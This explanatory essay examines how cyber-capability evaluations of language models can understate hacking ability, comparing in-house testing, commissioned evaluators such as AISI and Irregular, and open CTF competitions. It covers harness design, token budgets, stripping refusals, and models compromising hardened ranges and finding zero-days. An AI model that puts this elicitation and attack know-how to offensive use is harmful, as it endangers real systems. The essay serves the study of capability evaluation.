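# Open competitions and in-house teams as ways to find hidden AI hacking ability

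## Why one team's test can miss what a model can do

AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers test language models for offensive cyber ability, or skill at finding weaknesses in software and using them to break in. *The Evals Gap* (2024), by the AI safety evaluation organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie their release decisions to the results of such tests. A low score can help clear a model for release, but it is misleading if the model scored low only because the testers used it badly.

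Safety organisations usually do this testing in-house. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) proposed holding competitions open to any team, with prizes for those who get the best performance from the models. Both work at Palisade Research, which studies the offensive abilities of AI systems. They argue for competitions on the grounds that a model's score reflects the skill of the people testing it as well as the model.

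### Flags, harnesses and elicitation

The usual test of hacking skill is a capture-the-flag contest, or CTF. Each challenge hides a secret string, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable program or system, and contestants earn points by recovering it. In 2023, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues adapted the format for AI in *Language Agents as Hackers*. In one of their tasks, the model received a compressed disk image and the name of a file on it. The model unpacked the image, listed the disk's partitions, searched the one Linux partition for the file, printed the contents and submitted the flag it found.

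A language model can only write text, so it needs other software, called a harness, to run those commands. The harness gives the model tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to act. At each turn the model writes a command, and the harness runs it in a sealed-off environment and returns the output for the model to use in writing the next one. The model and harness together make up an agent. The harness also sets conditions that have little to do with the model's hacking knowledge, such as how many turns it gets, how much of its earlier work it can still access and which programs are installed.

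Elicitation means getting a model to perform a task as well as it can. Testers can rewrite the prompt, add tools, let the model plan before it acts and allow it several tries. They can also raise the token budget, which is the most text the model may read and write in one attempt, counted in tokens (short chunks of a few characters). In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that success rates on cyber tasks climb steadily as that budget grows.

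### Why failure proves so little

Demonstrated capability is what a model has shown in a particular test. Latent capability is what it could do with the best available tools, prompts and budget. The chance that a model solves a given task with harness *h* (including its prompts) and token budget *b* is *p*(*h*, *b*). A test estimates *p* for the few combinations of harness and budget its designers tried. Latent capability is the highest value of *p* over all the combinations that someone could put together with existing means, so the demonstrated figure is a lower bound on it, apart from sampling error.

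A success is therefore stronger evidence than a failure. Recovering a flag once shows that the model can do it, unless it remembered the answer or stumbled on a shortcut. A failure shows only that one setup did not work, and there is no obvious limit to the number of other setups.

Even when the setup stays fixed, a team can miss an ability by chance. In the spring of 2026 AISI ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ten times through a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, and the model completed the attack twice, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). A model with a true success rate of 20% will fail all ten runs about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). After ten straight failures, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit applies only to the harness tested, and somebody else might build a better one with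 which the model succeeds more often.

Apollo Research granted that failing to find an ability is some evidence that a model lacks it, but saw no principled way to quantify "how hard we tried", and so no way to turn a failed test into an upper bound on ability. It compared this to jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Developers search for them before release, and users then find new ones within hours or days. Weak elicitation is one part of a wider problem that Apollo's title calls the "evals gap". Rigorous safety statements would require more and better evaluations than those that exist.

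### CyberSecEval 2 and Project Naptime

Petrov and Volkov base their case mostly on two episodes from 2023 and 2024. The models involved are now several generations old, but the episodes are still useful because the papers give enough detail to analyze what produced the gains.

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, April 2024) describes a set of security tests built at Meta. Some tested buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than the reserved memory can hold and the surplus spills into adjacent memory. A generator produced small vulnerable programs at random, so no model could have seen them in training. The model had to supply an input of the right length and content to change a neighbouring variable to a chosen value, and it got half marks for changing the variable at all. A harder group of tests, on memory corruption more generally, asked for an input that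 would crash the program. The best scores were 5% on the buffer overflow tests and 24% on the memory corruption tests. Meta's team concluded that language models in their present state "aren't likely to disrupt" cyber attack and defence.

Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, objected to how Meta had posed the questions. The model saw a whole source file and had to reply immediately with only the attacking input. It could not reason in writing, run the program or fix an answer that was nearly right, and no human researcher works that way. Their harness, Project Naptime, gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and automatic checking of its answers. With up to 20 independent attempts of up to 16 steps each, the top scores became 100% and 76%.

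The jump from 24% to 76% compares two different models. In Meta's file of scores, *exploit tests*, the 24% belongs to Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral, while OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 16%. Naptime's 76% came from GPT-4 Turbo. Glazunov and Brand could not get Mistral's models to run reliably in their harness, so the table covers only GPT-4 Turbo.

| GPT-4 Turbo, average score | Buffer overflow | Advanced memory corruption |
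|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, one attempt (Bhatt and colleagues) | 5% | 16% |
| Meta's prompt, one attempt (rerun by Glazunov and Brand) | 2% | 16% |
| Same, with a more sensitive crash detector | – | 32% |
| Meta's prompt, twenty attempts (crash detector on for memory corruption) | 20% | 42% |
| Naptime, one attempt | 71% | 36% |
| Naptime, twenty attempts | 100% | 76% |
| Naptime, twenty attempts, easy shortcut removed | – | 55% |

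Buffer overflow tests give very clear evidence for better elicitation. With the new tools, the same model scored 71% in a single attempt, up from almost zero. Repeated attempts without them raised its score only to 20%, all of it from answers that earned half marks.

The memory corruption result is harder to interpret. The first improvement, from 16% to 32%, came entirely from compiling the programs with a tool that exposes memory errors, which caught crashes that had previously gone unnoticed. The Naptime harness then added only four points with a single attempt, but with twenty attempts it raised the score from 42% to 76%. Glazunov and Brand also found that many of the generated programs halted whenever they met an unexpected character, which let a model "succeed" without triggering the intended flaw. With that shortcut removed, Naptime raised the score at twenty attempts from 32% to 55%,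 which is still a large gain but considerably smaller than the widely quoted figures suggest.

Other models gained very different amounts from Naptime. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, barely improved on buffer overflows, scoring 19% without Naptime and 21% with it across twenty attempts. Google's small Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 26% in the same harness, but up to 72% when the researchers added one sentence telling it to find a vulnerability and exploit it. A tester who stopped before adding that sentence would have underestimated the model without knowing it.

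### InterCode-CTF and five weeks at Palisade

The other episode concerns InterCode-CTF, a benchmark of 100 challenges that Yang and colleagues took from a contest for high-school students. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a plain prompt and ten turns per task, and it solved 40. In December 2024, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues reported 95% on the same benchmark in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. Petrov and Volkov, who both co-wrote that paper, describe the rise as 40% to 92% in five weeks of elicitation. They use the lower figure because the 95% agent used a stronger model, o1-preview, to write its plans, while the 92% agent used only GPT-4o.

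They also credit the original 40% to GPT-4o, and here they are mistaken, since Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4. The slip happens to work against their own argument. Turtayev and colleagues ran GPT-4o in the original style of harness and it solved 26 of 85 tasks, or 30%, in one attempt. The same model in the new harness, with five attempts, solved 79. Ten attempts in the old harness had yielded 43, so repetition accounts for perhaps a third of the gain and the harness for most of the rest. (The total is 85 because the team dropped fifteen tasks, nearly all of which needed internet resources that were no longer available or the ability to see images.)

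The changes were all ordinary. The new harness kept the full history and allowed much longer outputs, whereas the old one had shown the model only its last five commands and cut each output to 500 characters. The team installed the programs the model had been trying to use. It raised the limit on turns, because agents often found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. It also had the model write out a thought before each action, an established technique called ReAct. When the researchers later removed these improvements one at a time, the largest loss from any change to the harness was eight tasks, from dropping a feature that forces the model to write its commands in a valid format. Even GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, solved 71 tasks in the new harness with o1-preview planning for it, whereas o1-preview had solved 49 in its single attempt in the old harness.

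Two doubts remain about the size of the effect. The team refined its agent on the same tasks that it scored, so some of the gain may not carry over to new ones. GPT models may also have seen part of the benchmark in training. The agent sometimes submitted flags from other tasks, and when the researchers told it to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, seven of them on tasks that looked easy anyway. Turtayev and colleagues could not rule out contamination. Contamination cannot easily explain the rise from 30% to 92%, however, because GPT-4o had the same training in both harnesses, although extra turns and attempts gave it more chances to use anything it had memorized.

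### Who does the testing

In both episodes, a single determined team, rather than a crowd, improved on another team's first try. Neither first try was a developer's serious attempt to find the limits of its own model before release. Yang and colleagues were academics introducing a benchmark, and Meta's headline scores came from other companies' models. The episodes show that a first score can be far too low, but they don't show who is best placed to raise it.

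A case closer to a release decision came in August 2025. OpenAI's own tests had put GPT-5 roughly level with its predecessor o3 on CTF challenges, and GPT-5 had failed every unaided scenario on a cyber range, a simulated network where testers can safely try a multi-step attack. De Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, then reported that GPT-5 far outdid earlier models inside the hacking platform that their company, XBOW, sells. On XBOW's internal benchmark, GPT-5 had a pass rate of 79%, compared with 55% for a mix of Anthropic's and Google's models in the same harness. This comparison measures the effect of changing the model, not the value of the platform, and XBOW has a product to promote. Still, it suggests that OpenAI's tests had missed a real difference between GPT-5 and earlier models. OpenAI had said in its safety report that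 its results were likely "lower bounds on model capability".

Such testing can be arranged in three ways. In an in-house evaluation, the developer's own staff design and run the test. They know the model best and can work on it before release, but they share one employer and one set of habits. In a commissioned evaluation, the developer gives special access to an outside company or public institute, such as the security company Irregular or AISI. The evaluator brings an outside perspective, but it is still a single team and usually works under terms agreed with the developer. In an open event, any team may compete with an AI agent of its own design. The organiser sets the tasks and prizes and leaves the elicitation to the entrants.

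### The argument for opening the test

Petrov and Volkov argue that later work beats earlier scores because knowledge of how to use a model accumulates, people put in more effort, or somebody gets lucky. A single team has only so much knowledge, effort and luck. They say crowdsourcing the work would "reduce the reliance on any single team's assumptions", and they propose doing it through elicitation bounties, which are prizes for getting the highest performance out of AI models on a set task. They tried the idea at two hacking competitions in March 2025. Their paper introduces crowdsourcing as an alternative to in-house work but ultimately recommends it only as a complement.

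The argument bundles together four claims, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

Petrov and Volkov call open evaluations a "fast, low-cost way to uncover overlooked capabilities" and point to a prize pool of only $7,500. But that figure leaves out the hours entrants worked. A fair comparison with an in-house team would divide the cost of all attempts by the number that succeeded, counting the same kinds of cost for both.

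The advantage of an open competition over a single team depends mainly on how much the entrants differ. If teams make different assumptions, they should fail on different challenges, and the number of challenges solved by at least one entrant should be clearly larger than the number solved by the best entrant. If everyone wraps the same few models in similar harnesses, the combined total will barely exceed the winner's score, and a developer could do as well by hiring the winner.

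The paper is less explicit about incentives to publish. Its authors expected security start-ups to enter because a place on a public leaderboard is good marketing, and their entries would reveal methods that otherwise stay inside companies. But a firm with an unusually good harness may prefer to keep it private, and a poor public result does a firm more harm than not entering.

Finally, Petrov and Volkov argue that competition results are useful to others. They think an AI's rank among human teams on the same challenges is easier to interpret and more relevant to policy than a benchmark score, and that developers could check their internal evaluations against it. Much of this usefulness depends on whether ranks can be compared across competitions when the challenges, human teams and models have all changed.

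## Running an in-house evaluation and checking whether it went far enough

To evaluate hacking ability in-house, a team starts with a threat, builds tasks, obtains a version of the model without safeguards, writes a harness, sets a token budget and repeats its runs. It then judges whether the model has crossed a risk threshold. Commissioned evaluators such as AISI and Irregular follow much the same steps. Ability can stay hidden at any step, and a team working alone has to catch its own mistakes.

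### Turning a threat into private tasks

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, places a model at its Critical level for cybersecurity if the model can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many hardened real-world critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. This definition is precise enough to design tests around. A team testing for this level needs properly defended targets, an agent that works alone, and instructions that state a goal but no method.

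Public CTF challenges are a poor match for real intrusions. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the institute moved from adapting such challenges to building its own cyber ranges because the challenges were unrealistic, too simple, and hardly represented the monitoring that a real intruder has to evade. They are also becoming too easy. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, RAND researchers also suggested that CTFs may be near saturation, when scores are too high to distinguish one model from another. They recommended testing against active defenders.

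AISI built The Last Ones, the 32-step range it used to test GPT-5.5, to see whether a model could link many steps together. The simulated attack runs from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates it would take a human 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Because AISI counts steps as well as finished attacks, it could see models improve before any of them finished. However, the network was an easy target because it had no active defenders and models weren't penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm.

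Evaluators keep tasks like these private so that no model can have seen the answers in training. Irregular has another way to get the same protection. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a suite of challenges built on current off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each challenge has a goal that the evaluators can verify, but nobody has planted a flaw or laid out a route to the goal. Some challenges require the model to exploit a known flaw in a realistic setup. Others depend on a flaw that nobody has yet reported, so no model can have memorized the answer, however familiar the product is.

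Searching for zero-days in widely used products suits a closed test better than a public one. GPT-6 Astra found several during Irregular's tests, and Irregular withheld the technical details because deployed systems may still contain the flaws. An organiser who opened the same targets to anyone would risk letting people it knew little about obtain working attacks.

### Obtaining a model that will cooperate

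A model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that cannot do it. Developers train their public models to refuse many hacking requests and add filters and account checks, so a tester with an ordinary account measures ability and safeguards together. Insiders can measure ability separately by switching off the filters or using a version of the model without refusal training. They can also do this before release, when the results can still change the release decision. A developer can give a commissioned evaluator the same access.

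Insiders can also train the model further. A short round of training can remove the refusals that remain, and a longer one on practice attacks can teach the model to use its harness better. Training may already explain part of what outsiders noticed in GPT-5. De Moor and Ziegler suspected that OpenAI had made a special effort to teach it to write long, correct sequences of shell commands. A large gain from extra training goes beyond latent capability, which concerns the tools, prompts and budget around a fixed model. It still matters to a developer, because anyone who stole the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could train it the same way.

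Outside testers found it harder to get access in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many cyber defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. In August OpenAI offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol, only to defenders it had vetted. Days earlier it had delayed its next model, Astra, because of the hacking ability the model showed in safety tests.

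OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts the company considers higher risk. The jailbreak tests measure how well Astra resists attempts to get forbidden help, not how often it would refuse a clearly labelled competition challenge. But OpenAI could easily consider an entrant's account higher risk if they launch hundreds of attacks in a weekend.

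Entrants can get around refusals by using open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and strip of safeguards. However, AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on offensive cyber tasks, and the gap has broadly held since (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Entrants in an open competition can therefore study an unprotected model as thoroughly as they like, but it usually won't be the model whose release is in question.

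Early access has a weakness too, because it tends to be short. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, with its cyber safeguards off. Four days are enough for many parallel runs in a working harness, but they would leave little time to discover that the harness was at fault and rebuild it, since a typical successful run took more than fifteen hours. Once a model is public, outsiders can tinker with it for months.

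### How far a larger token budget goes

Using the same harness for every model keeps results comparable across releases, but any weakness in that harness affects every model's results. A team can still find a good deal of hidden ability with its existing harness by letting the model work for longer.

Evaluators cap the tokens, turns, time or money that an agent may use in each attempt. These caps long seemed harmless because older models soon lost track of their work or got stuck, so a larger budget mostly made their failures longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how AISI and Irregular checked whether this was still true. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on part of its private task set. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

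The newer models made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved tasks that no model had solved before, some of them very late. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, so with a cap of 10 million, AISI would have recorded those tasks as out of reach.

Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If *S*(*b*) is the success rate at token budget *b*, and *b*₀ is a smaller starting budget, then

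*S*(*b*) ≈ *S*(*b*₀) + *k* log₂(*b*/*b*₀)

where *k* is the gain from one doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. Those budgets are about 4.6 doublings apart, which makes *k* about 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. The pattern has to break down eventually, since no success rate can exceed 100%, but a team can't know in advance where.

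None of these gains required a new attack technique. AISI did add a compaction tool, which let a model keep track of more of its earlier work within the limited amount of text it can take in at once, and Irregular used something similar. The two organisations could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the harness. But older models gained less in the same type of harness, so the ability to use a long run seems to come largely from the newer models themselves. AISI also warned that it had made too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, and that results from METR, another evaluation organisation, suggest the pattern may not hold for all software engineering tasks.

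The case for open events is weaker when a developer's test fell short because of a small budget, since the developer can fix that alone by spending more money and time, without new ideas. But a larger budget is a poor substitute for a good harness. On InterCode-CTF, GPT-4o gained much more from the new harness than from extra attempts in the old one. A better harness can raise the model's success rate at any given token budget.

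### How many runs are enough

Long runs leave less budget for repeats. On The Last Ones, AISI gave several models 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only 5 runs of up to 100 million. If all five runs fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Results vary a great deal between runs, so even a large apparent gain may be luck. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a paper introducing an openly available collection of cyber ranges, used a different set of networks and also lists high run-to-run variance among the weaknesses of current agents. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the model) of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier checkpoint, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Two equally able models that each succeed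 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in ten about a quarter of the time. Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, gave better evidence of progress. The newer checkpoint completed it in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it at all.

The team also has to decide which number to report. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of ten long attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% but solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. The average measures how much an attacker could rely on the model, but the number of scenarios solved at least once is more informative about latent capability.

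Each run needs a fresh copy of the environment. RAND observed one model using progress that another model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. The researchers raised this as a danger for real systems that have been only partly repaired. In an evaluation, this reuse would inflate the second model's score.

### Zero Energy, a network with no planted way in

After testing Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because AISI's ranges were weakly defended. It spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, called Zero Energy, and published the first results on 1 December. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim is to find out whether a model can discover and exploit an attack path by itself in a network where nobody has deliberately left one.

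The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design. Zorz (2026) describes the network in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The company's corporate, management and research systems each have their own Active Directory forest, a separately administered group of Windows accounts and computers. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and automated software watches the computers for signs of attack.

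The agent started on a machine with ordinary hacking tools and network access, but no login to any of the company's domains. AISI's only instruction was to recover the password hash of the research domain's main administrator account. (A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows an attacker can often use it in place of the password.) This setup comes close to the part of OpenAI's Critical definition about attacking a hardened target given a high-level goal.

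GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which implies a true success rate of at least 78% at the same 95% level. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 of the runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

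A tighter budget would also have hidden many of these successes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run used 73.1 million tokens. Under the 50-million cap from AISI's budget study, at least half of its successes would have been recorded as failures, assuming the model worked in the same way. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took longer, with a median of 42.6 hours compared with 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra.

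AISI listed many caveats, the most awkward of which is a mistake in the range itself. A misconfigured router let an agent disguise its connections as coming from inside the network, so it could reach protected services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. This shortcut was accidental, and the range had no planted route. Real networks contain such mistakes too, and GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same opening and still failed, so the comparison between models looks sound, but the claim that Zero Energy was fully hardened is harder to defend.

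Other gaps made the attack easier. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections because they worked badly in a simulation. These included Credential Guard, which isolates stored login secrets, and its absence may have mattered because the test's goal was to recover a login secret. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and no person or AI responded to alarms. The network was also small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now depend on cloud services. Zero Energy therefore shows that the two Astra models can defeat serious preventive defences when nobody responds to the attack, but it does not directly measure how they would fare against a watchful security team.

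AISI noted that a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could improve on these results. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed, so these changes could only make it faster. They matter far more for GPT-5.6 Sol, because a different team might have got it to succeed.

### Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra

Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, using FrontierCyber, CyScenarioBench and Atomic Challenges, a suite of short, self-contained tasks. Irregular and AISI found a similar gap between the two models, but Irregular was more cautious about hardened targets.

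| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved out of 226 | 34 | 86 |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
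| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

Most of the Atomic tasks were already too easy to separate the models, and only FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench show a large difference between them. Irregular graded the FrontierCyber challenges by predicting how hard each would be, and the predictions fit the results badly. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. It is still informative that no model solved an Elite challenge, but the label alone does not show what a model would need to solve one.

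Some of the new flaws that GPT-6 Astra found were serious. It found a memory error in a widely used open-source database system and wrote an attack that could run commands on the server. The attack worked on the latest release at the time. The model also took control of the part of a common browser that runs JavaScript, although Irregular had switched off the sandbox that would normally contain such an attack. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

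Irregular's account gives neither the token budget nor the number of attempts per challenge, so a reader can't tell whether the model is unable to solve the remaining 140 challenges or would solve some of them with five times the budget, as happened with some of AISI's tasks. AISI has asked evaluators to publish these limits for this reason, and found that they did not yet do so consistently.

The last step is to compare the results with the threshold. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI thought its own results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's definition can be met in either of two ways, and Zero Energy mainly tests the ability to carry out a whole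 attack from a broad goal, whereas FrontierCyber mostly tests the ability to find and exploit flaws in real products. AISI also counted a network as hardened that Irregular might not have.

OpenAI first said that Astra's preliminary results were strong enough that the company could not rule out the Critical level. It later wrote that it believed Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so, as the security news site OODA Loop reported. A developer that acts when it cannot rule out a dangerous ability is partly protected against weak elicitation, because it doesn't need proof that the ability is there. However, a misleadingly low score may never raise the doubt that would lead the developer to act.

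### GPT-5 and the tests that saw no improvement

In OpenAI's own tests in August 2025, GPT-5 did no better than o3 and could not complete even the easy cyber range scenarios without help. Yet the pass rate on XBOW's benchmark rose from 55% to 79% when XBOW switched to GPT-5.

These results don't directly contradict each other, because XBOW used different tasks and its 55% came from a mix of other companies' models, not o3. GPT-5 and o3 could in principle be equally good and both beat that mix. However, de Moor and Ziegler remarked that they "didn't get much joy out of o3" when they tried it in their platform. They gave no score for o3, but the remark suggests that XBOW saw a difference between GPT-5 and o3 where OpenAI saw none.

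XBOW based its headline claim of doubled performance on tests against live systems rather than on its benchmark. The company had demonstrated its agent on real targets at the Black Hat security conference. A week later it repeated the run with GPT-5 in place of the earlier models, and the agent broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time. The median number of steps it needed to produce a working attack also fell from 24 to 17.

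De Moor and Ziegler credited much of the gain to the platform, which has tools designed for language models, groups of agents that specialize in different types of flaw, and a coordinator that decides what they should pursue. But XBOW, which sells the platform, gave no benchmark score for GPT-5 without it, so the platform's share of the gain is unknown.

OpenAI had not claimed to have found the model's limits. Its safety report called the results lower bounds and warned that a better harness could "substantially increase observed performance". De Moor and Ziegler said they did not dispute OpenAI's assessment. OpenAI formally concluded that GPT-5 fell short of its threshold for High cyber risk. XBOW did not test for that threshold, so its results do not prove that OpenAI made the wrong release decision. But the warning about lower bounds is of limited use, because a developer can attach it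 to any result and it does not indicate whether the true figure is two points higher or fifty.

Irregular, which OpenAI commissioned to test GPT-5 and cited in the same safety report, had found the model smarter than earlier ones but unreliable. Sometimes GPT-5 identified the right approach but did not pursue it, either because it dismissed it as unlikely to work or because it tried simpler ideas that led nowhere. XBOW's coordinator and its repeated attempts from different angles may have made up for these failures, but neither company tested that explanation.

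XBOW, a different team with different tasks, saw GPT-5's progress from inside the closed process. This supports Petrov and Volkov's claim that a single team's assumptions can hide ability. It gives less support to their proposed remedy, because XBOW is one company with a private harness, and OpenAI could have learned the same thing by hiring it before release.

### Signs that an evaluation stopped too early

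The clearest sign that an evaluation stopped too early is that the success rate is still rising when runs reach the budget cap. The result then reflects the cap as much as the model's ability. AISI saw this with Mythos Preview, which was still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected further gains with a larger budget. Plotting success against the logarithm of the budget makes the trend easy to see. Other signs are a cluster of first successes near the cap and a cost per success that is still falling.

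Reading each failed run is worthwhile because the final score does not show why a run failed. Some runs fail because the model cannfind an approach. Others fail because of faults in the test: the model refuses, a program is missing, the harness cuts off an output or, as on InterCode-CTF, the model finds the flag too late to submit it. GPT-5 tended to find the right path and then abandon it, which also suggested that different prompting, or another agent to check its decisions, might have raised the score.

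Where in a task the model got stuck also matters. Mythos Preview failed AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part. AISI pointed out that the result did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. A team can start some runs from a later stage to find out whether the model could complete the rest.

A large gain from a small change is also a sign that the evaluation may not have gone far enough. In Project Naptime, one extra sentence in the prompt sharply raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score, which suggested that other easy improvements might remain. A team has better grounds for stopping when its last several changes to prompts, tools and budget have made little difference on tasks it did not use for tuning.

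Even then, the team has tried only its own ideas. If GPT-5 needed a coordinator that nobody at OpenAI had thought to build, staff there could have repeated their runs many times and obtained the same modest scores, with every curve flat. To find such a gap, someone else has to attempt the same tasks with their own harness.

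## Running an open competition for AI agents

In an open competition, the entrants handle the elicitation, but the organiser still has to recruit them, set a prize, choose challenges, connect the agents to the challenges, limit human help, keep the agents away from real targets and collect records. A mistake at any of these steps can hide as much ability as a bad harness would.

Palisade Research ran two such trials in March 2025 with Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking courses and competitions online. AI vs. Humans took place from 14 to 16 March and had 20 challenges. Cyber Apocalypse, which began five days later, is a large annual contest for human teams, to which Palisade added an AI track. Petrov and Volkov reported these results:

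| Agent | AI vs. Humans, solved of 20 | Rank among 403 teams | Cyber Apocalypse, solved of 62 | Rank among about 8,100 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 | 20 | 859 |
| Palisade Claude Code | 19 | 21 | 5 | 2,496 |
| FCT | 19 | 30 | – | – |
| imperturbable | 19 | 33 | – | – |
| Cyagent | 18 | 34 | – | – |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | 65 | – | – |
| Palisade React&Plan | 14 | 66 | 2 | 3,199 |
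| Palisade Aider | – | – | 3 | 2,953 |

CAI comes from the Spanish company Alias Robotics. A frontier developer, one of the companies that build the most capable models, entered FCT. Palisade entered Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with little more than a prompt for CTFs. It also entered React&Plan, the agent from its InterCode-CTF work. Claude Code solved almost everything at the first event and almost nothing at the second. Its hacking ability can hardly have declined in a week, so most of the difference must come from how the two events worked.

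### Entrants and prizes

Before AI vs. Humans, Palisade invited security start-ups, researchers and frontier developers, and let anyone register. Most of those it invited did not take part, but five outside teams did. Palisade invited the AI teams back for Cyber Apocalypse, and only CAI returned. Palisade ran the other three agents itself, so only one outside team contributed an AI agent to the second event.

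In November 2025 Hack The Box ran a much larger event, NeuroGrid. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 156 AI teams registered and 120 attempted at least one challenge. By then more people had a working agent, and NeuroGrid also offered a bigger prize and an interface built for agents. The entry numbers don't show which of these mattered most.

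An organiser can also reduce the work of entering. In CSAW's *Agentic Automated CTF 2025*, a contest from the cybersecurity event based at New York University, teams of up to three start from a working baseline agent and can request an API key. This helps small teams, but those that keep most of the baseline will also keep its weaknesses, which makes the contest less useful for finding hidden ability.

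Prizes have grown since AI vs. Humans, which had a $7,500 pool. NeuroGrid's top three teams won $50,000 in AI credits, according to *Neurogrid CTF*, an account by 0ca, the developer who came fifth. At about the same time, Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* offered $100,000 in cash and prizes to people who could break into networks through coding agents. AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the sponsors of Gray Swan's contests, so developers and governments already support outside testing through prizes.

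Credits awarded after the event don't increase the token budget during it. 0ca began with a free model and used the more expensive ones cautiously. 0ca tried Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, only on the last day, and it solved four of the remaining challenges, two of them rated Hard. 0ca later regretted not running every agent in parallel from the start. If an organiser handed out some of the credits beforehand, entrants could run their agents with a larger budget, and the results would depend less on how much money each entrant could afford to lose.

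The scoring rule also affects how long entrants persist. At both March events, speed broke ties between teams that had solved the same number of challenges. This encourages a fast finish, but someone looking for latent capability wants entrants to keep working on challenges nobody has solved. Codegate, an annual South Korean contest, uses a more suitable rule called dynamic scoring. The reporter 김 (2026), in *[현장] "KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경"* explains that a challenge loses value as more teams solve it. The largest reward therefore goes to a team that solves a hard challenge alone.

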